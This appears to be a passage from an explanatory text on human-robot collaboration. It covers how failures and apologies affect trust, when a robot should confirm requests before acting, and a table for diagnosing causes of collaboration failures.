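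The first failure lowered average trust from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7. Trust did not differ significantly depending on whether later failures were of the same kind. People who saw mixed failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure, but not after the third. For misplaced and dropped pieces, admitting the error raised trust, and the vague admission worked about as well as the full explanation and repair. After a freeze, admitting the error made no significant difference. Many participants took the freeze for thinking time, so the only effect of an apology may have been to alert them that something was wrong.

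The severity of the previous failure and what the robot had said about it also affected trust. A trust rating therefore depends on what happened in the last few minutes as well as on the robot, so a study that compares robots should vary the order in which people meet them.

A misread request is harder to notice than a dropped piece. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) had 32 people work with a robot that either understood their requests or misread them in plausible ways, and that either confirmed its reading before acting or acted without checking. Each person did a low-stakes task, stocking a shop, and a simulated high-stakes task, preparing an injection for a critically ill patient.

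The only factor that significantly affected whether people felt that they and the robot understood each other was whether the robot understood them correctly. When it misunderstood a request and acted without confirming, people had to spot the error, undo it and find another way to ask. One participant described "getting a bit resentful". Being asked to confirm obvious requests annoyed people in the shop, where one "just wanted to press a skip button", but many welcomed it in the medical task.

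The interviews are better evidence for this than the statistics. Each group had only eight people, and several standard errors in the analysis of effort are all 0.002. That is implausibly small for 64 ratings and suggests that the fitting procedure failed.

The finding does fit a simple calculation. If the robot misreads a request with probability $\epsilon$, a confirmation costs $c$ and an uncaught error costs $C$, the robot should ask when

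$$\epsilon C > c.$$

If the chance of a misreading is 10 per cent and the question takes 3 seconds, asking is worthwhile when an error would lose more than 30 seconds. Moving a tin to another shelf takes less time than that, so the question isn't needed. It is needed before powder goes into an injection, because nobody can take the wrong powder back out. A designer should also include annoyance in $c$, since it rises with every needless question.

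### From symptom to cause

Different faults can cause the same failure, such as a blocked doorway or spoiled soup. To find the cause, the designer changes one thing at a time and checks whether the failure stops.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The score is good, but the person undoes the robot's work | Wrong reward | Pay the person by the task reward for a few rounds. If the conflict stops, they normally want something else |
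| The robot works well with copies but blocks new partners in the same places | Wrong convention | Tell the person the robot's rule, such as "keep right". If the blocking stops, they had been following another |
| The robot does well with experts but gets stuck with beginners | Wrong model of skill | Give a scripted partner the same goal and habits, then add delays and slips. If the score collapses, the robot expects too much |
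| The robot changes course correctly, but too late to help | Late inference | Give the robot the person's goal at the start. If the delay disappears, the inference was too slow |
| The robot moves before the person's signal | Timing learned wrongly from demonstrations | Have the person sit still for five minutes, then repeat with shorter chunks |

The fourth test also helps with the first row. A robot that knows someone is making tomato soup and still adds onions has the wrong reward, however quickly it infers goals. Zhang, Liang and colleagues used another check that needs no change to the task. At every step, they read the partner's expected position from the agent's own prediction of the next state. If these predictions are right and the robot still gets in the way, the problem is how the robot responds, and a better model of the person won't help.

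A robot can also have two faults at once. Suppose it blocks people in a doorway 20 times an hour. Telling people its rule reduces this to 12, telling the robot their goals reduces it to 9, and doing both reduces it to 1. The designer then needs to change the convention and speed up the robot's inference of people's goals, because either repair alone would still leave people stuck about ten times an hour.
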